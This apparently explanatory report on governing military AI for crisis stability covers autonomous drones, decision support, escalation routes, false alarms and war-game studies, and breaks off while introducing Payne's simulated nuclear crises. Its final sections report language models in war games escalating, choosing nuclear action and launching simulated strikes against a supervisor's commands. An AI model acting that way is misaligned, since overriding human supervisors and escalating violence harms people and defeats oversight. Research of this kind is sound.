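# Governing Military AI to Prevent Conflict and Keep Crises Stable

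## What does it mean to govern military AI for stability?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to command and weapons. Artificial intelligence has no agreed definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, treats it as a catch-all term for techniques that let computers solve problems that previously required human thinking, such as interpreting an image or producing language.

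Governing military AI for stability means giving priority to preventing wars that none of the governments involved want. Governments have discussed one part of the subject, weapons that choose their own targets, for more than a decade, but mostly as a question about the laws of war. A smaller body of proposals starts from the worry that AI used by rival armed forces could help cause an unwanted war.

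### What armed forces use AI for

Much military AI is used far from any weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, a 2025 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues list software that routes supply convoys, predicts which spare parts a unit will need, runs training simulators and helps with recruitment. The use of AI closer to the fighting has grown quickly. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still expected near-term military use to be limited and incremental, but the United States, Russia and Ukraine have since gone beyond that.

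In intelligence work, AI sorts through imagery, intercepted signals and sensor data faster than analysts can. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines separate data streams. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

Maven is also a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses information or recommends actions to a human commander. It is best known for speeding up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. It also reports that officials credit the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.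 That figure comes from the Pentagon's own chief digital and AI officer, and it does not show how many of the targets were the right ones.

Cyber operations are the newest of these uses. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the task force trains the agents and runs them in a sealed test environment before letting them into the Army's live network, where human operators check their work and retrain them. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that none had yet strayed. US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations across all the services, requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million in 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns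 to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*).

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think no person guided them. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and they sent no radio signals. Each carried a cheap Nvidia minicomputer loaded with terrain images and code for recognising certain kinds of target. An operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where it picked out something to hit, such as a propane tank. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The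 evidence is good but one-sided, since the investigators belong to a country at war with Russia. The wreckage the reporters photographed also came from other drones in the attack.

The case also shows how hard the definition is to apply, because a person chose the target if it was the gas station, but a machine chose it if it was the tank. Diplomats in Geneva have a similar disagreement over wording. Bruun and colleagues record that India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, while most other states think that "select" already includes "identify". A narrower definition would leave more weapons outside any future rule.

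Such weapons are still the exception. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judges that they do not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years. Both armies do use machine vision at scale, but it locks onto a target after an operator has chosen it.

### Stability and escalation

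Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or believes it must. A government that does not want war may still attack if it thinks the other side is about to, and the other side may be reasoning the same way. Strategic stability is the wider condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or enter an arms race. Missile submarines are the usual example. If two rivals each have some hidden at sea, neither can destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so a surprise attack gains little and neither needs to build more missiles to feel safe from one.

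Escalation is a rise in the scale or violence of a conflict. Governments sometimes escalate on purpose, but the two kinds that matter most here are unintended. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but doesn't expect the other side to find the act so threatening. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act.

Suppose that two countries, Norland and Sudland, dispute a strait. Norland sends uncrewed aircraft along the coast to follow Sudland's patrol boats, and Norland's admirals consider these flights routine. The route happens to cross the roads where Sudland hides its mobile missiles. Sudland's generals conclude that Norland is preparing to destroy the missiles, so they scatter them and make them ready to fire. This is inadvertent escalation, because Norland chose the route deliberately but misjudged how the flights would look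 to Sudland. Suppose instead that a navigation fault sends one aircraft into a patrol boat, killing the crew, and Sudland shells the airfield. This is accidental escalation, because nobody in Norland ordered the collision. Better testing might have prevented the collision, but it would not have helped with the flights over the missile roads, where Norland needed to know what Sudland feared.

AI somewhat blurs the line between accidental and inadvertent escalation. CNAS points to autonomous systems that follow their programming but do something their commander would not have wanted a human to do in the same situation. No part has failed, but nobody chose the act. This fits best under accidental escalation, because whoever wrote or approved the instructions made the mistake in advance. Many policy writers, including CNAS, use "inadvertent conflict" loosely for both kinds of escalation.

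### Where the human stands

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine's actions. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes an action and takes it only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

When an operator picks a tank and the drone then locks onto it, a human is in the loop for the choice of target. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas, so no human was in the loop after launch. But a system's degree of human control can change. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, describes drones and missiles that continue homing after they lose the link to their operator, so jamming alone can take the human out of the loop.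 Policy can also change the degree of control. Eubank said that Army Cyber Command wants to reduce the guardrails on its agents step by step as they learn. A week later, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reported him as saying that the command is constantly refining human oversight.

The phrases also give little indication of the quality of the human's review. Strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days come to about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Many officers worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone looked at a given target, but the pace shows why "a human approved it" can mean anything from an hour of study to a glance.

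For this reason, diplomats have looked for a better term than "the loop". Human control means that a person must make, or be able to stop, a given military decision, but states disagree on how much this requires. In 2025, negotiators in Geneva moved towards the wording "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun and colleagues report that Austria and Pakistan held that the laws of war already implicitly require such control, while the United States saw it as useful guidance for obeying the law, not a legal duty.

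### Three aims that governance can put first

The oldest aim is to protect civilians under the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before an attack. Most of the Geneva debate on autonomous weapons concerns these duties. Optimists hope that AI will help armed forces meet them. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that software could combine blast radius, population density and time of day to advise a commander on whether a strike would be proportionate. The record so far gives this hope little support. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that AI targeting under Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven system, reduced harm or made strikes more accurate.

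A second aim is responsible use within a country's own forces, which a government can pursue almost entirely without talking to a rival. This involves legal reviews, training, clear lines of accountability, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to show that a system does what it should. The difficulties are practical. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of a system that performs well in the desert but may fail in snow. A model that changes with new data also needs testing again after it enters service.

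The third aim, preventing wars between states, cannot be met that way, because it depends on what the rival sees and believes. The three aims often support one another. A drone that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, for example, is bad for civilians, for its owner and for peace. But CNAS warns that even AI systems that function properly could cause problems for international stability, and in such cases the aims diverge.

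A country could build software that searches satellite and drone imagery for a rival's mobile nuclear missile launchers and sends their positions to accurate, non-nuclear missiles. The laws of war would allow attacks on the launchers in wartime because they are military objects, and few civilians would die because the launchers sit in empty forest. If the software had passed its tests and an officer had to approve every strike, a lawyer concerned with civilians and an engineer concerned with reliability might both be content. But the rival's leaders would see that they could lose their means of retaliation in the first hour of a war.

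An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a crisis. Suppose the rival loses nothing if peace continues, 60 if it strikes first, and 80 if it is struck first. If its leaders put the probability of an attack on them at *p*, their expected loss from waiting is 80*p*. Striking first looks better only when 80*p* exceeds 60, which means they think an attack is more than 75 per cent likely. Now suppose the software makes their launchers easy to find, which raises the loss from being struck first to 120. The threshold falls to 50 per cent, and an ambiguous warning that they would previously have waited through could now persuade them to fire. Real leaders do not calculate so precisely, but the threshold would fall whatever numbers were used.

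The same tracking could also calm a crisis. Better intelligence can make a rival's strength easier to judge, which CNAS thinks might prevent some wars. A government that can see the other side's launchers in their garages also has a reason to wait. Much depends on whether the rival believes the software is meant to watch its launchers or to destroy them.

The aims can also diverge the other way. The Zaporizhzhia strike killed three civilians and raises serious questions under the laws of war. But it gave no nuclear power reason to fear a disarming attack, and it happened during a war already in its fifth year. A framework concerned only with stability would do little to protect people like those at the gas station, which is one reason many states and campaigners prefer to begin with a ban on such weapons.

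### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Governments that put preventing war first have two kinds of tools, confidence-building measures and arms control. A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as notification or a hotline, that makes rivals easier to understand without limiting their forces. CNAS describes these measures as actions states take alone, in pairs or in groups, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. Arms control is an agreement that limits what states may build, deploy or use, often with verification, which is how one party checks that another is complying.

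The Cold War provides an example of each. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how United States and Soviet warships and aircraft should behave when they met, so that a close pass or a mock attack would not end in shooting, but it did not require either navy to give up a ship. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required both countries to destroy a whole class of ground-launched missiles and to admit inspectors to watch the destruction. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether a party must give something up, not in legal form, since governments signed both.

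Confidence-building measures are therefore easier to agree on, but they leave the dangerous capability in place. A hotline might help the rival get through a false alarm, but the launcher-hunting software would still find launchers. Arms control could remove the capability or restrict its use, provided each side believed it could catch the other cheating.

### What a stability-first framework has to settle

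AI, which CNAS compares to computers or the internal combustion engine, has too many uses for any treaty to cover them all. Governance for stability should focus on the uses that directly affect crises, such as software that warns of a missile attack, tracks a rival's nuclear forces, operates inside a rival's networks or steers uncrewed craft in disputed waters. Convoy routing and recruitment have little effect on crisis stability. Platforms such as Maven fall in between because they do both harmless and alarming work with the same code.

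Proposals for governing military AI include notification, hotlines, common technical standards for testing, and limits on AI in nuclear command and control (the warning, communication and decision systems through which governments order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons). These measures differ in how much governments must give up and which failures they guard against. A testing standard, for example, addresses accidents but does little to reassure a rival who fears a weapon that works as intended.

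Which countries should take part is just as unsettled. An agreement among the United States, China and Russia would cover the largest nuclear arsenals and could be small enough to negotiate. But it would leave out most of the world, including countries that can already build autonomous weapons from parts costing a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell its minicomputers in Russia, but Ruberry notes that they are available there through resale markets. A United Nations process would include all countries, but Persi Paoli and colleagues find that states disagree on what counts as military, since some armies also police borders and fight organised crime.

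Compliance with limits on autonomy would be harder to verify than compliance with limits on missiles, which inspectors could count. Autonomy is largely a matter of software, and a drone that waits for its operator can look the same from outside as one that does not. Ukrainian investigators could work out how the Zaporizhzhia drones operated because they had wreckage with no antenna and an unencrypted computer. A peacetime inspector would be looking at an intact drone, and its owner could load different software the next day.

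## How could military AI start or widen a war that no government wants?

In most accounts of an AI-caused war, people still make the final decision, but AI changes what they know, how long they have to think or what they believe about the other side. AI could lead to such a war in seven main ways, and in a real crisis several would probably happen at once. No known war has started in any of these ways, so the evidence comes mostly from older automated systems, financial markets and reasoning about incentives.

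### Less time to decide

When one side uses AI to find targets and coordinate attacks faster, its rival has to speed up too or risk losing before it can respond. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that this leaves less time for human judgement. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how the same pressure could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear a sudden conventional defeat may adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. They may also give local commanders authority to launch. A false report could then start a nuclear war.

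The danger depends partly on how quickly a country can launch its nuclear weapons. As SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, explains in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A leader can stop the escalation by waiting for a second source to confirm a reported attack. SIPRI also suggests requiring several people to authorise each critical step, though both safeguards take time.

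A calculation with invented numbers shows why that time matters. Suppose an attack is under way on 1 day in 100,000, and the warning system catches 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet days. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be one real attack and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be right only about 1 per cent of the time.

If a second system, equally accurate and with errors unrelated to the first system's, also reports an attack, the probability of a real one rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. If it reports nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000. Leaders who must act before the second report arrives cannot tell these cases apart. If they retaliated after every alarm, about 100 of every 101 retaliations would start a war by mistake.

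Even if AI made false alarms ten times rarer, a single alarm would still be wrong about 91 per cent of the time, so a better sensor would not make up for losing the check by a second system. The second system must also fail for different reasons than the first, because one flawed AI model interpreting data from both could produce two false alarms.

In a crisis, leaders would reasonably consider an attack more likely. If they put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000, one alarm would raise it to about 50 per cent. The leaders with exposed missile launchers in the earlier example would prefer to fire first at roughly that level. A second report would raise the figure to 99.9 per cent if it confirmed the alarm and lower it to 1 per cent if it did not.

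American commanders had time to check the warning on 9 November 1979, when computers at the North American air defence command reported a Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that the warning woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to call President Carter when he learned it was false. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a technician had loaded a training exercise into a live computer, and satellite data failed to confirm any missiles six minutes after the warning.

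### Machines reacting to machines

Suppose Norland and Sudland, the two countries disputing a strait, both patrol it with automated craft. Norland's drones switch on their targeting radar when a boat approaches quickly. Sudland's boats treat targeting radar as the start of an attack and jam it. Norland's drones treat jamming as an attack and fire. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they turn a routine encounter into shooting within seconds.

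Trading algorithms have produced a similar spiral. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* draws the comparison with the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell more than 9 per cent in five minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official investigation, which found that high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 stock index contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Software at the exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the price rallied more than 40 points over the next three minutes.

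The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay proposes that treaties require a similar "circuit breaker" in military systems. The breaker would scale back attacks when measures such as the number of combatants or battlefronts rose too quickly. But nobody controls a battlefield the way a financial exchange controls its market, and the essay concedes that an aggressor might learn to stay below the threshold.

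A person watching the exchange in the strait would probably intervene too late. Commanders could do more beforehand, when they decide which actions a machine may take by itself. If Norland's drones could retreat without permission but needed permission to fire, the sequence would stop at jamming.

### Conditions the designers did not foresee

Machine-learning systems learn from examples and can fail when real conditions differ from those examples. Horowitz points out that a system for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulations, because there are no large collections of real attacks. Enemies can also cause errors deliberately. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes data poisoning, which corrupts the training examples, and spoofing, which feeds false signals to a system in use. In each case, the system could mistake something harmless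 for an attack, and a government might respond as if the attack were real.

In 1983, an unforeseen condition caused a false alarm in a Soviet satellite warning system, although its software did not use machine learning. The Soviet Union had added the satellites that year to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that checked their warnings. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the system reported an American missile launch, then four more.

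In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) conclude that high clouds above a missile field in Montana had probably reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce interference from sunlight, but near the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up to produce such a reflection.

Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Russia Matters, he also took into account that ground radar showed no attack. He reported a malfunction. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same missile fields from a second angle, so that a reflection could affect only one view at a time.

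Analysts disagree about how close this came to war. Chatham House thinks the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. But several levels of command stood above Petrov, and Soviet plans relied on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not in response to a satellite warning alone. Even so, Petrov stopped the error early by using evidence that the satellite software did not use.

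### Operators who trust the machine too much

Another officer might have believed the computer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without examining it critically. After thousands of correct results, operators may stop checking, then approve a rare error and pass it to their commander. Horowitz gives the example of American Patriot air-defence units in 2003, whose misplaced confidence in the system's identification of friend and foe led to friendly fire.

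He also cites research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitoring a task did worse with a highly reliable but imperfect aid than others did with none. Those with the aid missed events it did not point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when instruments that were always right contradicted it.

An operator can break this chain, but needs an independent source of information, enough time to consult it and permission to disagree. Petrov believed that investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat, and such treatment would discourage other officers from reporting doubts.

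Too little trust can also be dangerous. Horowitz expects enthusiasm for a new system to give way to distrust, especially after accidents, even as the technology improves. A leader who distrusts the system might ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false.

### Actions the other side cannot interpret

If a Norland drone fires on a Sudland boat, Sudland's leaders may not know whether an admiral ordered the shot, the software misjudged the situation or someone hacked the drone. If they assume the shot was deliberate and retaliate, Norland's leaders, who ordered nothing, will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. CNAS notes that a drone could raise tensions just by crossing a border.

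Leaders on both sides could stop this. Sudland could ask for an explanation before retaliating, and Norland could quickly admit a fault. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) argues that such an admission would be more credible if the country had already disclosed the weakness responsible. But a government that had ordered the shot could offer the same excuse.

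Norland might also be unable to recall the drone if its radio link failed. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which the armies fought because they had not yet heard that a peace treaty had ended the War of 1812.

The war in Ukraine provides some evidence against this route. Shoker and colleagues observed in 2024 that autonomous weapons there did not appear to provoke more escalation than remotely piloted drones. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, so they had little reason to wonder whether an attack was deliberate. Countries at peace would find a first shot harder to interpret.

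### Threats to nuclear forces

As in the earlier example, software that searches for missile launchers can give the launchers' owner a reason to fire first. A country can also threaten nuclear forces without meaning to, because many military systems serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. SIPRI gives the example of a state that uses AI in a cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of forces. The attacker might want only an advantage in a conventional war, but the victim could respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

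Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drone attacks among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not used them, which suggests that such limited attacks need not cause nuclear escalation. Russia might respond differently if its leaders thought an attack was about to disarm them.

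Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make a disarming attack practical. A mobile launcher may move after a drone finds it but before a missile arrives, and the attacker would have to hit launchers across a large country at once. Tracking submarines would take a great many sensors and better batteries, as well as AI.

SIPRI also expects large, varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. Fear of a capability can affect policy before the capability exists. SIPRI judges that concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which it expects to become more autonomous, is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

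The attacker's political leaders could stop this chain of events by ruling out strikes on satellites, radars and command posts that also serve nuclear forces, provided their advisers knew which ones those were. Leaders on the threatened side could wait if they were confident that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. Horowitz thinks governments with that confidence are also less likely to use AI dangerously in their own nuclear systems.

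### Racing to deploy

An arms race would make the other routes more likely. A government that fears that its rival will deploy a new system first may cut testing short, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Both could end up with unreliable weapons that neither would have fielded without the race.

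CNAS called this a "race to the bottom" on safety in 2021, although it thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown and military spending on AI was still modest. Mishra and colleagues cite estimates that this spending doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* adds that the United States, Russia and China are now in a three-way nuclear competition while all three speed up their work on military AI. A step one of them takes against another may alarm the third.

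Officials who approve new military AI systems can break the chain of events that leads to an unwanted war by refusing to field any system that has not passed its tests. In peacetime they may have months to decide, but CNAS notes that the pressure to hurry is greatest just before and during wars.

### Sisson's model of an AI crisis

Governments cannot guard against every possible cause of an unwanted war at once. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson proposes a way to sort the causes and decide which to address first. Her proposal came out of a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between experts and former officials without government authority. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the dialogue since 2019.

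Sisson divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases:

- **Initiation:** an AI system fails, or a government uses one in a dangerous or provocative way.
- **Action:** other states observe what the system does.
- **Effect:** the action harms people, infrastructure, military forces or the environment.
- **Response:** the harmed state limits the damage, engages the attacker's forces or retaliates.

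If the response also relies on AI, it creates new chances for failure or provocation, and the crisis can spiral.

She lists three types of technical failure that could start a crisis. The first is an error in the model that engineers can identify. The second is an error they cannot identify, as with a "black box" system or malicious AI. In the third, nature distorts a signal, as sunlight did in 1983.

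Her four types of government use depend on whether a government disrupts something's function or destroys it, and whether it does so intentionally or through an accident or unauthorised act. Jamming a satellite is disruption, for example, while shooting it down is destruction. Inadvertent escalation counts as intentional use because the government intends the act, even though it does not intend the war that might follow. Short decision times and excessive trust matter most in the response phase, where they make a hasty retaliation more likely. Arms racing happens before the first phase, so the model does not really capture it.

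Sisson then gives three ways of ranking what to govern. One is risk, which she defines as the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects, but nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Suppose that drone collisions have a 10 per cent chance of causing a crisis each year and do 1 unit of harm, while a failed nuclear warning system would do 10,000 units. The failure is ten times as great a risk as the collisions (1 against 0.1) if its probability is 0.01 per cent, but only a tenth as great if its probability is 0.0001 per cent. Both probabilities are tiny, and no record of past crises shows which is closer to the truth.

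Another method counts the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system could cause a crisis, though some will be missed. The last considers how soon a technology will be ready for military use, and governments would have to update those forecasts regularly. Sisson sees no reason to think any of the three would work better than the others.

Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, finds maturity the most practical but warns that it could miss a technology that suddenly comes into use. He would deal with mature systems first while monitoring newer ones. He also wants armed forces to log cases where a system's decisions differ sharply from what they expected, so they can tell faults in the model from outside causes. Such logs could eventually help estimate some of the missing probabilities.

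His broader objection is that even an excellent ranking would not produce stability without political trust and legal norms. He argues that crises rarely come from machine failure alone, because governments also misread each other and sometimes act with hostile intent.

Sisson accepts that her model leaves out the technical detail and the politics, but says she deliberately simplified it to help well-intentioned people in both countries prepare for a time when agreement becomes possible. That is a fair defence of the four phases, but negotiators would still have to choose a ranking, and Sun's combination of maturity and monitoring gives them more guidance.

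### How AI could steady a crisis

Many of the arguments above assume governments will use AI carelessly. Horowitz notes that armed forces want systems that work and that leaders want to keep control over escalation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are adopting AI rapidly, but not for nuclear decisions, where they feel little pressure to save money or staff.

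AI could also give leaders more time to deliberate by recognising a missile launch sooner, and software that drew on separate data could provide the second check in the false-alarm illustration. In 1983, a program that tracked the position of the sun might have helped Petrov work out that sunlight was causing the flashes the satellite detected.

The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that AI decision support should be compared with the process leaders have now. An American president warned of a nuclear attack would have to choose among options under extreme time pressure, and better decision support might improve that choice. The essay acknowledges that a leader could in practice hand the decision to the machine.

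Monitoring and diplomacy might benefit too. Many missiles and bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and Sun suggests combining data from several sources to judge what it means when one is activated. He also proposes adding technical checks to crisis communication channels to help governments tell a malfunction from an attack. But AI can imitate a leader's voice or writing, and Colin Kahl, an American participant in the dialogue, wants the two countries to protect their official channels against such fakes.

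Horowitz concludes that there is too little evidence to tell whether AI will make nuclear crises safer or more dangerous. Much depends on what governments do with any extra time AI gives them. If AI gave Norland ten more minutes of warning, its leaders could use them to check whether the warning was correct. But they would lose those minutes if Sudland used AI to attack faster, or if Norland's generals rewrote their plans to retaliate ten minutes sooner.

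## What do war games and experiments show about escalation?

Researchers have no real cases to study, so they build artificial crises and observe what happens. In a war game, players act as commanders or governments and respond to a scenario. In a survey experiment, researchers ask many people nearly the same question, randomly varying one detail to see whether the answers change. More recently, researchers have also had large language models, the systems behind chatbots, play the governments.

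### Losing a drone instead of a crew

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, draws on a war game involving AI and autonomous systems. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. They also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

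The researchers call their work exploratory, and one game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is. The game supports their recommendation that armed forces assess whether a new system could cause escalation before using it in a conflict. It also gives governments some reason to tell each other what their autonomy settings mean, because rivals can respond to a signal only if they can see it.

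Removing the crew from an aircraft can also calm a crisis. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran the same scenario seven times and changed only the type of aircraft that the players lost. The 28 players had military experience and, in teams of three to five, played planners at an American air operations centre. A fictional country shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

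All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred responses such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions or a show of force. One team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the crewed-aircraft teams is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, although it comes from a single scenario with American players.

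The teams that lost a crewed plane had also lost four colleagues, so the games can't show whether the deaths or the type of aircraft mattered more. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey experiment with 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

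Lin-Greenberg warns that players may take more risks than they would in a real crisis because they have little at stake. That makes the drone teams' restraint more convincing, but real officers may be less willing to strike than the other teams were. Governments have behaved similarly, though. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 the United States answered Iran's destruction of a $130 million Navy drone with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard.

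Despite this restraint, drones may make confrontations more likely. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft when it was a drone. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave there, adds that leaders may start more confrontations when they do not have to risk their own people. He expects these conflicts to be more frequent but generally less intense.

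RAND's game and Lin-Greenberg's seem to disagree about uncrewed systems because they tested different things. Lin-Greenberg's drone had a remote pilot, and the players had half an hour to think about its loss. In RAND's game, the speed of autonomous systems caused the trouble. Shooting down a remotely piloted drone kills no crew, which removes one reason to retaliate, but if machines respond by themselves, people have no time to decide against retaliating.

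Lin-Greenberg's games also did not test what happens when a drone kills someone on the other side. The results support using clearly uncrewed aircraft for risky patrols, but they are not evidence that autonomous weapons would keep a crisis calm.

### Advice from an algorithm

When software identifies an aircraft as hostile, the risk of escalation depends partly on whether the operator believes the software. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use such advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion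 was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after advice from an algorithm. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with some background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that people with a little knowledge of AI trust it too much, and that greater knowledge corrects this.

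That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because their main measure counts every change of answer, including when someone sensibly drops a wrong answer after good advice. The researchers also did not assign people different levels of AI knowledge, so another difference between the groups could explain the pattern, and a training course might not reproduce it.

People also changed their answers more often when researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained. When the adviser was described as still in training, people followed the algorithm more often than the human, which suggests that some people trust even an unfinished AI system. These results modestly support thorough operator training and clear labels showing how much testing a system has had.

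Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are reasonable stand-ins for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. But their participants had only five practice rounds. They also didn't have to decide whether to shoot, so the experiment tests only one step on the way to escalation.

### The first games between language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally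 chose violent or nuclear action.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. They were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and did not adjust properly to different kinds of opponent. The experts' responses give some idea of what counts as unusual aggression.

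A larger 2025 study by Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including some designed to reason at length before answering. Fujimoto and Benz report that better reasoning did not remove the danger, and that models launched simulated nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands. All these models are old, so the studies are better evidence of a recurring problem than of how today's models would behave.

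### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London designed longer games in which each side could build a reputation. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models acted as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army.

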